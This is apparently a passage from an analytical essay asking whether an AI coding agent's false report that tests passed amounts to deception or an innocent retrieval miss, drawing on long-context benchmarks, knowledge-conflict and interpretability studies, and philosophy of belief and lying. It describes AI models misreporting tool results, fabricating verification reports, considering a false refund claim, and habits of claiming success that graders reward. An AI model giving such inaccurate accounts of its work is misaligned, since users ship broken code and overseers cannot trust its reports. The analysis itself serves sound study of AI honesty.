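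GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only the passage containing the answer, and 56.1% when it received no passages and had to rely on its training. When it received 20 or 30 passages and the one containing the answer was in the worst position, it scored lower than it did with no passages.

Liu and colleagues also tried a task with no language to interpret. Each model received a list of paired random identifiers and had to return the partner of a given identifier. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, while several other models struggled with 140 or 300 pairs. Putting the question before the list as well as after it made performance on this task nearly perfect, probably because these models process text from left to right, so a question at the end cannot influence how they process the material before it. But repeating the question barely changed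 the results for the Wikipedia questions.

An agent that runs a test suite knows to check the log for whether the tests passed. It is more likely to miss facts it wasn't looking for, such as a warning about a skipped database migration in the output of an unrelated command. If its final report then says that nothing unusual happened, an innocent mistake is more plausible than it would be if the report had misstated the test results.

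All of these models are long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest. The comparison between a model's accuracy with the fact in a bad position and its accuracy without the fact is still useful, because it shows that a fact in the context can contribute nothing.

### Wording and inference

The needle test is easier when the question repeats words from the needle, because attention heads can match identical words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this overlap. In a typical example, the needle is that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To connect the two, the model has to use a fact from its training, that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version replaces Dresden in the question with Saxony, the state that contains it, which adds a second step.

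GPT-4o scored 99.3% in short contexts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. It had the background knowledge, as the short-context score shows, so the added text must account for the loss. The results for Llama 3.3 70B separate the effect of wording from the effect of length, because all three of these scores come from contexts of 32,000 tokens:

| Relation between question and fact | Llama 3.3 70B at 32,000 tokens |
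|---|---|
| Question repeats the fact's wording | 98.5% |
| One step of inference | 56.2% |
| Two steps of inference | 25.9% |

The model almost never missed the fact when the wording was direct, even in a long context. Scores dropped further when Modarressi and colleagues added a distractor that shared words with the question but did not answer it. On the two-step questions, the total length of the context mattered more than the fact's position, so "lost in the middle" describes only part of the problem.

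Small models still struggle with this test. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that as the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% to 17.2% and Qwen3-4B's from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a more conventional question-answering task, Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. Adjusting how Qwen2.5-7B encodes position based on the question raised its average score on the harder test from 28.5% to 46.1%. The method gives the model no new facts or reason to be honest, so the misses it prevents were failures to use information already in the context.

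Test logs vary a lot in how closely their wording matches the question. A log containing "3 failed" shares the word "failed" with the question of whether any tests failed. A log that ends in "exit status 1", with no count and no mention of tests, indicates the same problem to anyone who knows that a non-zero exit status means failure. Both logs make the fact available under the definition given earlier, but a model is more likely to miss it in the second.

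### Length without distraction

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that can find a fact in a long context can use it as well as it would in a short one. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, split each into the evidence and the question, and put filler between the two. To measure retrieval, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question exactly, and counted any deviation as a failure.

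With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. In another task, the context listed the values of 50 variables and the model had to add up three of them. Its accuracy dropped by 59 points from 96% within about 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score dropped by only 8 points.

In one of their examples, the model is asked for x3, given that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 equals x2 + 46. Without filler, it answers 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it works through the conditions, writes that x2 equals 100, and repeats this two steps later. In the next step, it writes that it does not have the value of x2 and cannot answer. This contradicts both the context and what the model wrote one step earlier. If the statement had been about failing tests, many evaluators would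 have taken the earlier line as proof that the model knew the truth and lied.

Du and colleagues also blocked the model from attending to the filler. The filler then put distance between the evidence and the question but could not dilute attention as in the toy calculation. Llama's accuracy on the addition task still fell from 97% to 47% with 30,000 blocked tokens. Du and colleagues connect this drop to a bias in training, which exposes models to some positions more than others. Accuracy also fell when they moved the evidence right next to the question and put 30,000 spaces in front of both, by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B.

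The models showed "perfect retrieval" by reciting the evidence in one run, but they solved the problem in another, without reciting it first. The recitation shows that a model can retrieve the evidence when asked, not that it did so while solving the problem. It may have missed part of the evidence, or encoded it internally and failed to use it. This matters for labelling false reports because, in either case, a model that can repeat the test results on request may still have written its report without using them.

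The paper's remedy supports this reading. The model recited the evidence, then solved the problem in a new, short prompt containing only the recitation. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. An agent that copies the test summary into its notes just before writing the report gets part of this benefit, though the rest of the session remains in its context.

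Larger commercial models suffered much less. With 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still scored 100% on the addition task, and GPT-4o lost one point on general knowledge and seven on school mathematics. Chroma's *Context Rot* found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and members of the Claude 4 family, became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. (Chroma sells software that selects passages for models to read, so it benefits from the view that long inputs are a problem.)

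### Facts spread over several turns

In real sessions, users often give facts a few at a time, and the model writes answers in between. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One instruction is a school problem that asks how long it will take a boy called Jay to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later turns give the rates and the target, at most one piece per turn. The study ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations across 15 models, with a second language model playing the user.

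When models received an instruction in pieces over several turns, their performance fell by an average of 39% compared with receiving it all at once. Two turns were enough to cause a drop. Information lost in splitting the instructions explains little of this, since models that received all the pieces together as a list kept 95.1% of their original performance.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to see what kind of failure this was. They defined aptitude as the score at the 90th percentile of the runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could usually still solve the task in a good run but failed far more often in a bad one. Removing the randomness from word selection, by setting the sampling temperature to zero for both the simulated user and the model, did not help much,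 and unreliability remained at around 30 points.

In these conversations, the same model with the same instruction often scored 50 points lower in a bad run than in a good one, with no incentive to fail. This complicates the common inference that if a model reports a fact correctly in one run and falsely in the next, it must have known the fact and chosen to misreport it.

Much of the trouble seems to come from the model's own earlier answers. Models often proposed a complete solution before they had the necessary facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept those assumptions after the user supplied the real values. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns. Longer answers made the problem worse, probably because they contained more assumptions that the model could later mistake for the user's requirements.

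In a further experiment, the user repeated every piece of the instruction in a single message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o's average rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it had scored 90.9% when it received the same list with no conversation before it. The last message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the remaining gap of about 14 points must come from the preceding conversation, including the model's own mistaken attempts.

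Similarly, the coding agent might write early on that "this fix should make all the tests pass", then receive a log with three failures, and still report that all tests pass. Both the prediction and the log are in its context, but the prediction is worded much more like the final report.

There is some disagreement about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models fail because they misjudge what the user wants when the request is incomplete, not because they lack the capability. That seems right for the first few turns, when a model has to guess whether to answer or ask for more detail. It is less convincing for the experiment with the final repetition, where the user has spelled out the whole request. Neither explanation involves an aim to mislead.

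The divided conversations are also harder than many real ones, because an agent's user may give the full task at the start and a test result usually arrives in one piece. The finding applies most directly to sessions in which the model commits to an answer before it receives the decisive fact.

### What current models still miss

Models have become much better at finding literal text in a very long context. A common test of this is MRCR. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* explains that the model reads a long artificial conversation and must retrieve one particular instance of a repeated request. In the version with eight needles, the model might have to reproduce the third of eight poems on the same subject without confusing it with the other seven.

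In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) listed scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and a million. In the latter range, OpenAI reports higher scores for its next models, with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which also scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. CodingFleet gives 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, well below its predecessor's score. A newer version does not necessarily miss fewer facts, so an evaluator needs the figures for the model that wrote the report.

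Models still make more mistakes when they have to combine many facts from their context than when they only have to find facts stated there directly. In GraphWalks, the context lists the connections in a large network. In the "Parents" version, the model has to find the points that link directly to a given point. In the "BFS" (breadth-first search) version, it has to follow links outward for several steps. Agentpedia, citing the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, reports that with a million tokens of context the model scored 97.5 out of 100 on Parents and 79.4 on BFS. With 256,000 tokens, it scored 91.1 on BFS.

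Models show a different weakness on realistic documents, where they often leave out important information. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests them on long, fragmented medical records of the kind that insurers review. The best accuracy was 98.9%, from GPT-6.2 Sol, but the best completeness was only 64.8%, from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Even the best current models therefore leave out something important in at least a third of these hard cases. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest share of responses that were both complete and free of claims contradicting the record, at 43.9%.

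Whether contradictions have practically disappeared depends on the model, which the accuracy figure alone doesn't show. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was complete in 64.8% of responses, and both complete and free of contradictions in 41.7%, so about 23% of its responses were complete but contradicted the record somewhere. This may be partly because a response that covers more of the record makes more claims and so has more chances to get one wrong. The task gives the model no motive to misstate a stranger's medical history, so such errors are a useful baseline for how often strong models contradict long documents without intent to deceive.

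The evidence from legal documents is less clear. Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 73.19%, in August 2026 on Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026), a private test on long credit agreements. Vals AI has retired the test because scores have stopped rising. Unclear questions or disputed answers could explain this as well as missed clauses, so the remaining 27% can't be treated as the rate at which the model failed to find information.

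There is less evidence on long interactive sessions. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models sometimes treated a new message during a task as a new goal and lost track of the original request or earlier constraints. It describes GPT-6 Astra as better at incorporating such messages, but this is the company's description of its own product and it gives no score. Laban and colleagues measured the 39% drop in models from early 2025, so it shouldn't be applied to current models without a new test.

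### When an innocent miss is likely

The same false report can be easy or hard to excuse, depending on the session around it. For the coding agent that reports 41 passing tests, the relevant differences might look like this:

| Condition | Miss unlikely | Miss more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The context is a few hundred tokens | The context is several hundred thousand tokens |
| Position | The log comes directly before the report | The log is followed by hours of other work |
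| Wording | "3 failed" | "exit status 1" |
| Distractors | The agent ran the tests once | Four earlier logs show 41 passes |
| Inference | The log states the number of failures | The agent must combine results from several files |
| Turns | The agent has not yet commented on the tests | The agent has already announced that they pass |

The combination of long context and indirect wording caused most of the failures. Llama 3.3 70B handled 32,000 tokens when the wording was direct, and GPT-4o handled indirect wording when the context was short. A long session alone therefore does little to explain why a current model would overlook a plainly worded summary line.

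A short context that states the fact verbatim removes nearly every known reason a model might miss it. There is little other text to compete for attention, the relevant words match the question directly, and the model needs no inference. Test logs also tend to report failures more than once, with a line for each failing test and then a total, so the model would have to miss the fact several times. None of the experiments above found frequent failures by a strong model under such conditions. Experimenters might therefore vary the length of the context, because a retrieval failure is unlikely to explain a report that stays false when the context is short.

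Even if an agent rarely misses facts in its context, a miss may still explain a false report. An evaluator normally starts with a report already known to be false and has to work out which of several rare events produced it. Suppose an agent overlooks a plain failure line in one short session out of 10,000 and deliberately hides one equally often. Leaving other causes aside, half of its false reports are then innocent. The low rate of misses supports a charge of concealment only if concealment is more common than misses, and retrieval benchmarks don't measure how often agents conceal failures. Ruling out a miss doesn't establish concealment either, because the agent may have taken in the failing lines and still written what it had expected to see.

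## When prior expectations override what the context says

In an *override*, the model picks up a fact from its context, but a prior expectation or a habit from training determines what it writes. Premise 3 could then be true while premise 4 is false. Even if picking up the line "3 failed" amounts to knowing about the failures, the coding agent did not misreport them in order to mislead anyone.

### Conflicts between context and trained knowledge

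Researchers have mostly studied overrides with questions about the world, because they can easily write a passage that contradicts something the model learned in training. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model could answer correctly from a passage, then replaced the answer throughout the passage. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. The question was whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the model still answered Germany. They measured this habit with a memorisation ratio:

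M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of answers that match the original passage and p_s the share that match the altered one. Models trained on questions from Google searches gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on questions about news articles up to 75%. The ratio rose with model size, from 60 million parameters to 11 billion. Training on altered passages almost eliminated the habit.

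Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 newer open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models still tended to rely more on memory, though model families differed a lot. The wording of the question could have an even larger effect, and for Qwen3-14B it alone shifted the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. An evaluator who gets the truth with one wording and a falsehood with another therefore can't assume that the model's motive changed.

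Current commercial models nearly always accept what a lone document says. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a false sentence about a fact such as who directed a film. In one version, the model saw the sentence before answering. In another, it answered first, and the user then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a third, run on a smaller sample, the model was instructed to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

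| Model | Document alone | After answering first | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When the instructions told the models to rely only on the document, all five followed it every time. GPT-5.5 could evidently read and use the sentence, so a retrieval failure does not explain why it did not adopt the sentence's claim in the last column. The strength of the prior also mattered. After answering first, Claude adopted the false answer for 95.3% of obscure subjects but 71.7% of well-known ones.

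These figures have limited bearing on the test log for two reasons. First, the documents were false, so a model did well to keep its correct answer, whereas the log is the best evidence about the tests. Second, the questions were about the world rather than the documents. A model that names the right director despite the document misreports the document only if it also says that the document names that director. A false test report is closer to a false statement about what the document says.

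Tool results can be even harder to override than documents. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) asked small open models factual questions, recorded their answers, and then gave them a tool result known to be right or wrong. When the model had been right and the tool was wrong, the four instruction-tuned models kept their correct answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. A 70-billion-parameter model did so in 21%. If tool results usually override correct knowledge, an agent's vague expectation should rarely override a plain test log, at least in models like these.

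The same experiment shows that models can settle such conflicts without mentioning them. Annotators read 120 responses in which a model had given the tool's wrong answer, and none of the responses acknowledged a disagreement. In two of the four model families, a probe of the model's internal activity still ranked the correct answer near the top. These models had nothing to gain from hiding a conflict about a trivia question. A test report that doesn't mention a conflict between the log and the agent's expectation is therefore weak evidence of concealment.

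### How copied and stored information compete

Attention heads copy information from the context into a running internal state, which every layer updates. Each layer's other main component, a feed-forward network, transforms the state at each position separately. Researchers generally think these networks store much of what a model learned in training.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, proposed that these components compete when a model contradicts a document it has just received. They measured each side with a score:

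context score = cos(e, x)

knowledge score = JSD(q_before, q_after)

The context score is the cosine similarity between the final internal state for the token the model is writing and the average final state of the context tokens that an attention head attends to most. The knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction of the next word. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions obtained from the internal states just before and just after the network. Subtracting a weighted sum of the context scores from a weighted sum of the knowledge scores gives an estimate of how likely the response is to be a hallucination.

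In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. Knowledge scores in the later layers were higher in the hallucinated responses. Sun and colleagues also disturbed the heads that copy from the context and amplified the feed-forward networks they had linked to hallucination. Both changes reduced the likelihood of truthful responses more than the same changes to other components did. Sun and colleagues found that the copying heads sometimes failed to attend to the relevant text, but more often the heads attended to it and the model later lost the information.

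That finding suggests how the coding agent could misreport the test results even after reading the log correctly. An attention head could copy "3 failed" from the log into the model's internal state, and later layers could then raise the score for "all tests pass" above the score for "3 failed". The model could do this without representing the user or what the user will believe.

The evidence for this mechanism is moderately strong. The knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the prediction, and that change need not come from stored facts. The method scored about 0.75 at detecting hallucinations in hand-labelled responses from Llama 2 7B, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so much of the variation remains unexplained. Some of the hallucinations were also statements that the document neither supported nor contradicted.

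*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) separates the two sources more cleanly in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, by shuffling one component of its internal state. When a passage conflicted with the model's own answer, the model normally preferred the passage's answer in 88% of cases, but shuffling in layers 20 to 23 reduced this to 37%. The drop was much smaller on a second set of conflicts, from 98% to 85%, so the size of the effect depends on the material. The model's accuracy on questions it had to answer from memory, with no passage, changed by at most one point. Damage to the use of context can leave a model fluent and well informed but inclined to answer from memory.

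### Finding the place without using the fact

A model can also take up a fact only partially. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave small open models the identifier-matching task from *Lost in the Middle*, with 100 pairs in each list. They trained probes on the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. Each probe predicted which of 11 positions in the list held the right pair, so random guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

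The probe on the best layer identified the position almost perfectly, even when the model gave the wrong identifier or said the key was not in the list. On a second task, with questions about 30 documents, the best probe was less accurate, but still more accurate than the model's answers at every position tested. The model's answers tended to be more accurate when a probe could identify the position from an earlier layer.

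Lu and colleagues call this "know but don't tell", which sounds like an accusation of withholding, though the probes found only the location of the fact. They acknowledge that a model may know the location and still fail to use what is there. Similarly, a person can remember that a phone number is at the top of a page and be unable to recite it. A probe that could read "the result is in the last log" from the coding agent's activity would show that the agent had found the log, but not that "3 failed" was ever a candidate for the report.

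### The tool result that Claude Opus 4.6 misreported

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives unusually direct evidence of expectations overriding context in a strong model. While working on a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 491, the model called a tool that returned 492, then told the user that the tool had returned 491. Automated audits had found that when a tool returned an inaccurate or surprising result, the model typically claimed that it had returned the expected one.

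The case looked suspicious at first because Anthropic found active features related to bugs and deception. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers have matched to a concept. Anthropic then computed an attribution graph, which estimates how features contribute to a particular output. The graph showed two mechanisms competing to determine the number. One attended to the tool result and promoted an answer ending in 92. The other, which prevailed, attended to an answer ending in 91 that the model had worked out while reading the problem, before it called the tool.

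The model had therefore processed the tool result, but its own earlier calculation outweighed it. Anthropic concluded that the model did not write 491 with intent to deceive. The timing of the deception features alone supports this conclusion, because they were active on tokens after the number and so could not have caused the model to write it.

They may still matter for what the model did next. Anthropic applied an activation oracle, a model trained to describe internal activity in words, to the token after "491". It described an assistant trying to give "a subtly wrong answer". When the model wrote the user's next message, it produced questions about whether the output was really 491. Anthropic infers that the model recognised the discrepancy after creating it. That seems plausible, but 491 was the right answer to the problem, so the oracle's description is not quite accurate. Users might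 also ask "are you sure?" after a truthful report, and the card doesn't say how often the model produces such questions in that case.

The model's sentence contains a true claim about mathematics and a false one about the tool. It gives the user the right answer but would hide a bug from anyone checking the tool. The model could reasonably doubt that 492 solved the problem. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists wrong data from the tool and misuse by the model among the causes of conflicts between a tool's output and a model's memory. But the context left no doubt that the tool had returned 492, so the availability criterion would label the model's statement deceptive.

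The same system card includes reasoning that looks much more like concealment. In a vending-business simulation run by the company Andon Labs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked under a prompt stating that only its bank balance counted. It had promised a customer a $3.50 refund and not sent it. In its reasoning, Claude acknowledged this and considered telling the customer that the refund had gone through. It rejected the idea because it was dishonest and would bring more emails, then returned to the option of not paying. The false message appeared in this reasoning as a way to influence the customer, an element missing from the attribution graph for 491.

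*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's next Opus model. In one case, a tool returned nothing and the model fabricated an elaborate report. In another, it marked items as verified in production when nobody had verified them. Both could result from the model's expectations of how such work normally turns out, or from concealment. No attribution graph is available to help distinguish the two explanations.

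### Errors that favour the model

False reports of success make an agent look better than it is, which makes them seem motivated. Expectation alone can produce the same bias. Suppose that in 1% of runs the test log fails to determine the agent's report, and the agent then writes the ending that training has made most familiar, which is "all tests pass" 95% of the time and "some tests failed" otherwise. The errors would look like this:

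| True result | Runs | Log fails to determine the report | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some tests failed | 10,000 | 100 | 95 |
| All tests passed | 10,000 | 100 | 5 |

The agent falsely reports success 19 times as often as it falsely reports failure, although the example includes no benefit to the agent. This weakens the comparison Shkolnikov proposed between falsehoods that bring an advantage and those that don't. A lopsided result rules out errors that are equally likely in both directions, but either concealment or a strong expectation could produce it.

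Training could create that expectation without ever rewarding a false report. Suppose developers reward a coding model when its work passes the tests. In the rewarded runs, "all tests pass" is usually true, and training reinforces that sentence along with everything else the model did. The model may learn to end coding tasks with the sentence, with only a weak dependence on what the test log shows. Training on users' approval could also make the model more likely to agree with users. If the tests fail but the user has written "that should fix it", both tendencies make the model more likely to report that they passed.

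An evaluator can separate the effects of expectation, a wish to look successful, and a habit of agreeing with the user by choosing tasks where they would lead to different reports. Programmers often write a test before the feature it covers and run it to confirm that it fails. If such a test unexpectedly passes and the agent reports that it failed, expectation explains the mistake better than a wish to look successful. If the user says "I bet this broke something" and the agent falsely reports failures, a habit of agreement is a more likely cause. An agent that misreports only when the truth would reflect badly on its work is harder to excuse.

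### Whether a habit of reporting success is deceptive

Some people would call the habit deceptive regardless of how it operates in a particular run. Mowshowitz considers the Opus 4.7 cases serious alignment failures even though they don't reflect a universal goal, and says that catching a human doing such things even once would be a very bad sign. The comparison is fair as a standard of conduct but less useful for inferring intent. A person who has just read "3 failed" hardly ever writes "all passed" out of habit, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar with a three-digit number.

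A better argument for the deception label is that the habit may have arisen because it misled graders. If graders read agents' reports during training without checking the logs, and reward the ones that describe finished work, false reports of success earn reward because graders believe them. The model need not think about any reader when it later writes such a report. Biologists use much the same reasoning when they describe harmless hoverflies as deceiving birds with their wasp-like stripes, without attributing a plan to the flies.

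This makes the training history important in the test-log example. If the agent learned to write "all 41 tests pass" from runs in which it was true, the false report is a habit carried over to a case it doesn't fit, and calling it deceptive adds little. If the agent learned the sentence because graders believed and rewarded false reports, the report is deceptive in the broad sense that does not require intent, but it still does not satisfy premise 4, which is about what the speaker is trying to do. Records of what developers rewarded could help decide between these histories, but the session's transcript could not.

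Both habits need correcting because the user releases broken code either way, but the remedies differ. If the log only weakly influences the agent's report, having the agent copy the result line into the report might be enough. That would help less if training rewards the agent for convincing graders. Developers would then have to check reports against logs during training.

Habit also becomes a weaker excuse as a session continues. If the agent's internal state registers the mismatch after it writes "all 41 tests pass", as apparently happened with 491, it can correct itself in the next sentence. If it doesn't, that might only mean that the recognition didn't affect its output. But if the user then asks whether any tests failed, and the agent says no with the log still in its context, expectation explains this second false statement less convincingly than the first, because the question directs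 the agent back to the failing lines.

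## Whether having a fact in context amounts to knowing it

An agent that denies the failures even when the user asks about them seems to know that they happened. Premise 3 extends that impression to every fact in a model's context. Missed lines and overrides already make the premise doubtful as a description of how models work, but whether it is true also depends on what "knows" means. Philosophers and courts use several standards for knowledge, and the coding agent meets some of them but not others.

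Most philosophers hold that knowing something involves believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief*, a person believes whatever they take to be the case, and only a few of their beliefs can be at the front of the mind at once. So the agent would not need to be thinking about the three failures to believe that they occurred.

### Stored beliefs and beliefs not yet formed

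A woman on a bus believes that her sister lives in Leeds even while she is thinking about the traffic. Philosophers call this a dispositional belief, in contrast to an occurrent belief, which is present to the mind at the time. In 1994 Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from mere dispositions to believe. The woman has never considered whether her sister's street has fewer than nine thousand lamp posts, though she would agree at once if asked. On Audi's distinction, she does not yet believe this and is only disposed to form the belief. She has stored her sister's city and can retrieve it, but has stored nothing about the lamp posts.

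An unread line in a test log doesn't fit neatly into either category. "Unread" is slightly misleading for a model, because the network processes every token in its context before it writes the report, so the line "3 failed" leaves some trace. If the model can draw on that trace whenever the tests are relevant, the trace works much like the memory of the sister's city. If nothing later draws on it, the line is more like a conversation at the next table that someone hears but couldn't repeat.

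When a log ends in "exit status 1", the model has received the exit status but still has to infer that something failed, so at best it is disposed to believe that. The disposition may also be weak in long contexts, as the *NOLIMA* results suggest. The definition of an available fact allows a few such inferences, so it includes facts that the model does not yet believe, even on a generous account of stored belief.

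### Otto's notebook

The best philosophical support for premise 3 is the argument that beliefs can be stored outside the head. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Before Inga searched her memory, she already believed that the museum was on 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. On their view, information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, wherever it is stored.

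If a notebook entry can count as a belief, so can text in a model's context. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a physically identical twin of Otto whose notebook lists the museum's address as 51st Street, and who therefore believes the museum is there. Two copies of the coding model with the same weights but different logs would be similar, since only their contexts could make one believe that the tests failed and the other that they passed.

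Clark and Chalmers, however, do not count all accessible information as belief. They ask whether a person believes the contents of a page before reading it, and they decline to give a categorical answer to every such puzzle. They list four features that make Otto's case clear, and a language model's context has some of them.

The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts on a matter it covers without consulting it. A model likewise cannot produce anything without its context, but a particular line may have little effect on its answer, because the model can write the answer from memory or from its own earlier working. Clark and Chalmers add that they would be much less likely to credit Otto with a standing belief if he consulted a guidebook only once. A log that arrives once and that the software clears a few tool calls later is more like the guidebook than the notebook.

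Otto can also retrieve the information easily. Clark and Chalmers compare him with Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind. They say she still has her beliefs as long as she can reach them, but they would be more reluctant to say so if she had to struggle and only sometimes succeeded. A short log with a plain summary line clearly meets the condition of easy access. The models that Laban and colleagues tested often solved a task in one run and failed it in the next, so they are more like Lucy when she struggles.

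The third condition is that Otto automatically endorses what he finds in the notebook. In *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, a discussion on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf argues that a person can retrieve a name for a face without believing it is the right name. On his view, an accessible trace is a memory, and it becomes a belief only when the person endorses it. Similarly, an agent that suspects its test runner is broken may accept that the log lists three failures but doubt that the code has three faults. That doubt could excuse the agent for saying "the code works", but not for saying "the log shows 41 passes".

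Finally, the address is in the notebook because Otto consciously accepted it earlier. Most of a context fails this condition, because something other than the model, such as a test runner, put the text there. Clark and Chalmers concede that this condition is arguable, because people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception. An agent's own notes come closest to meeting it. If the agent reads the log, writes "three parser tests still failing" in its notes and later reports success, the case that it believed the tests were failing is much stronger than if the failures appeared only in the log. Even then, one has to drop the word "consciously" or defend it separately.

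Clark and Chalmers expect "belief" to apply less clearly when fewer of these features are present. A recent, plainly worded log that the agent has already acted on has most of them, while a line buried under hours of other work may have hardly any. Premise 3 covers both cases, so it is false as a generalisation, although it may well be true of the first.

### What a liar has to believe

Under the most widely accepted definition of lying, a person lies by telling someone else something that the speaker believes is false and intends the listener to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) calls this the traditional definition. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else,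 but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner has still lied, because lying depends on what the speaker believes. Under this definition, the coding agent lies only if it believes that some tests failed.

A speaker who says something false is not lying just because they have the true belief stored. A father who calls his daughter by her brother's name knows her name, and nobody thinks he has lied. Someone who moved house last month may give the old address on the phone and only notice the mistake later. Both speakers have the right belief stored, but it plays no part in producing what they say. Otto makes the same kind of slip if he tells a friend from habit that the museum is on 51st Street while he has the correct address in his pocket.

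Premises 3 and 4 therefore rely on different meanings of "knows." Premise 3 is most plausible when "knows" covers stored information that the model could retrieve. Premise 4, which infers an attempt to mislead, is plausible only when the knowledge is active while the speaker is talking. The argument is valid only if "knows" means the same thing in both premises, but either meaning leaves one of them weak. A correct answer when someone asks about the failures shows only that the model has the information stored.

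Some philosophers think a person can lie or deceive without believing that what they say is false. The encyclopedia cites Seana Shiffrin and Thomas Carson, who hold that a speaker can lie by asserting something without believing it to be true. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives a similar case of deception, in which Michael has no idea what condition a bridge is in but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, when it is not. A definition by Carson covers this case because it requires only that the deceiver intentionally cause someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe to be true.

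Under this weaker condition, an agent that never ran the tests and has no view about them can also lie by announcing that they pass. Its context contains no contrary fact, so premise 3 is unnecessary in that case. But an agent that overlooks the failures and expects success believes that the tests pass, so it meets neither version of the condition. Carson's definition of deception also keeps the word "intentionally", so it doesn't support premise 4.

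### The objection that models have no beliefs

All of this assumes that a language model can have beliefs. One objection is that a model only predicts likely text, and that saying it believes something is a mistake or at best a loose way of speaking. If so, premise 3 is always false and no model has ever lied.

The usual reply, in the spirit of Clark and Chalmers, is that a state is a belief if it plays the role of one. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, adopts Gilbert Ryle's idea that a belief is a tendency to do many different kinds of things. In Ryle's example, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin readily says so and agrees with others who say so. One would also expect that person to stay off the ice. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be opening the file that the failing test covers, rerunning the test after an edit,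 and holding off on releasing the code. If an agent does all this, "it believes the parser test failed" explains and predicts its behaviour well. The explanation does not require the agent to be conscious or to have beliefs about anything else.

The functional reply answers the objection but somewhat weakens premise 3. If belief consists in a wide range of tendencies, neither a line of text in the context nor an internal trace that a probe detects can amount to belief unless it affects what the agent does.

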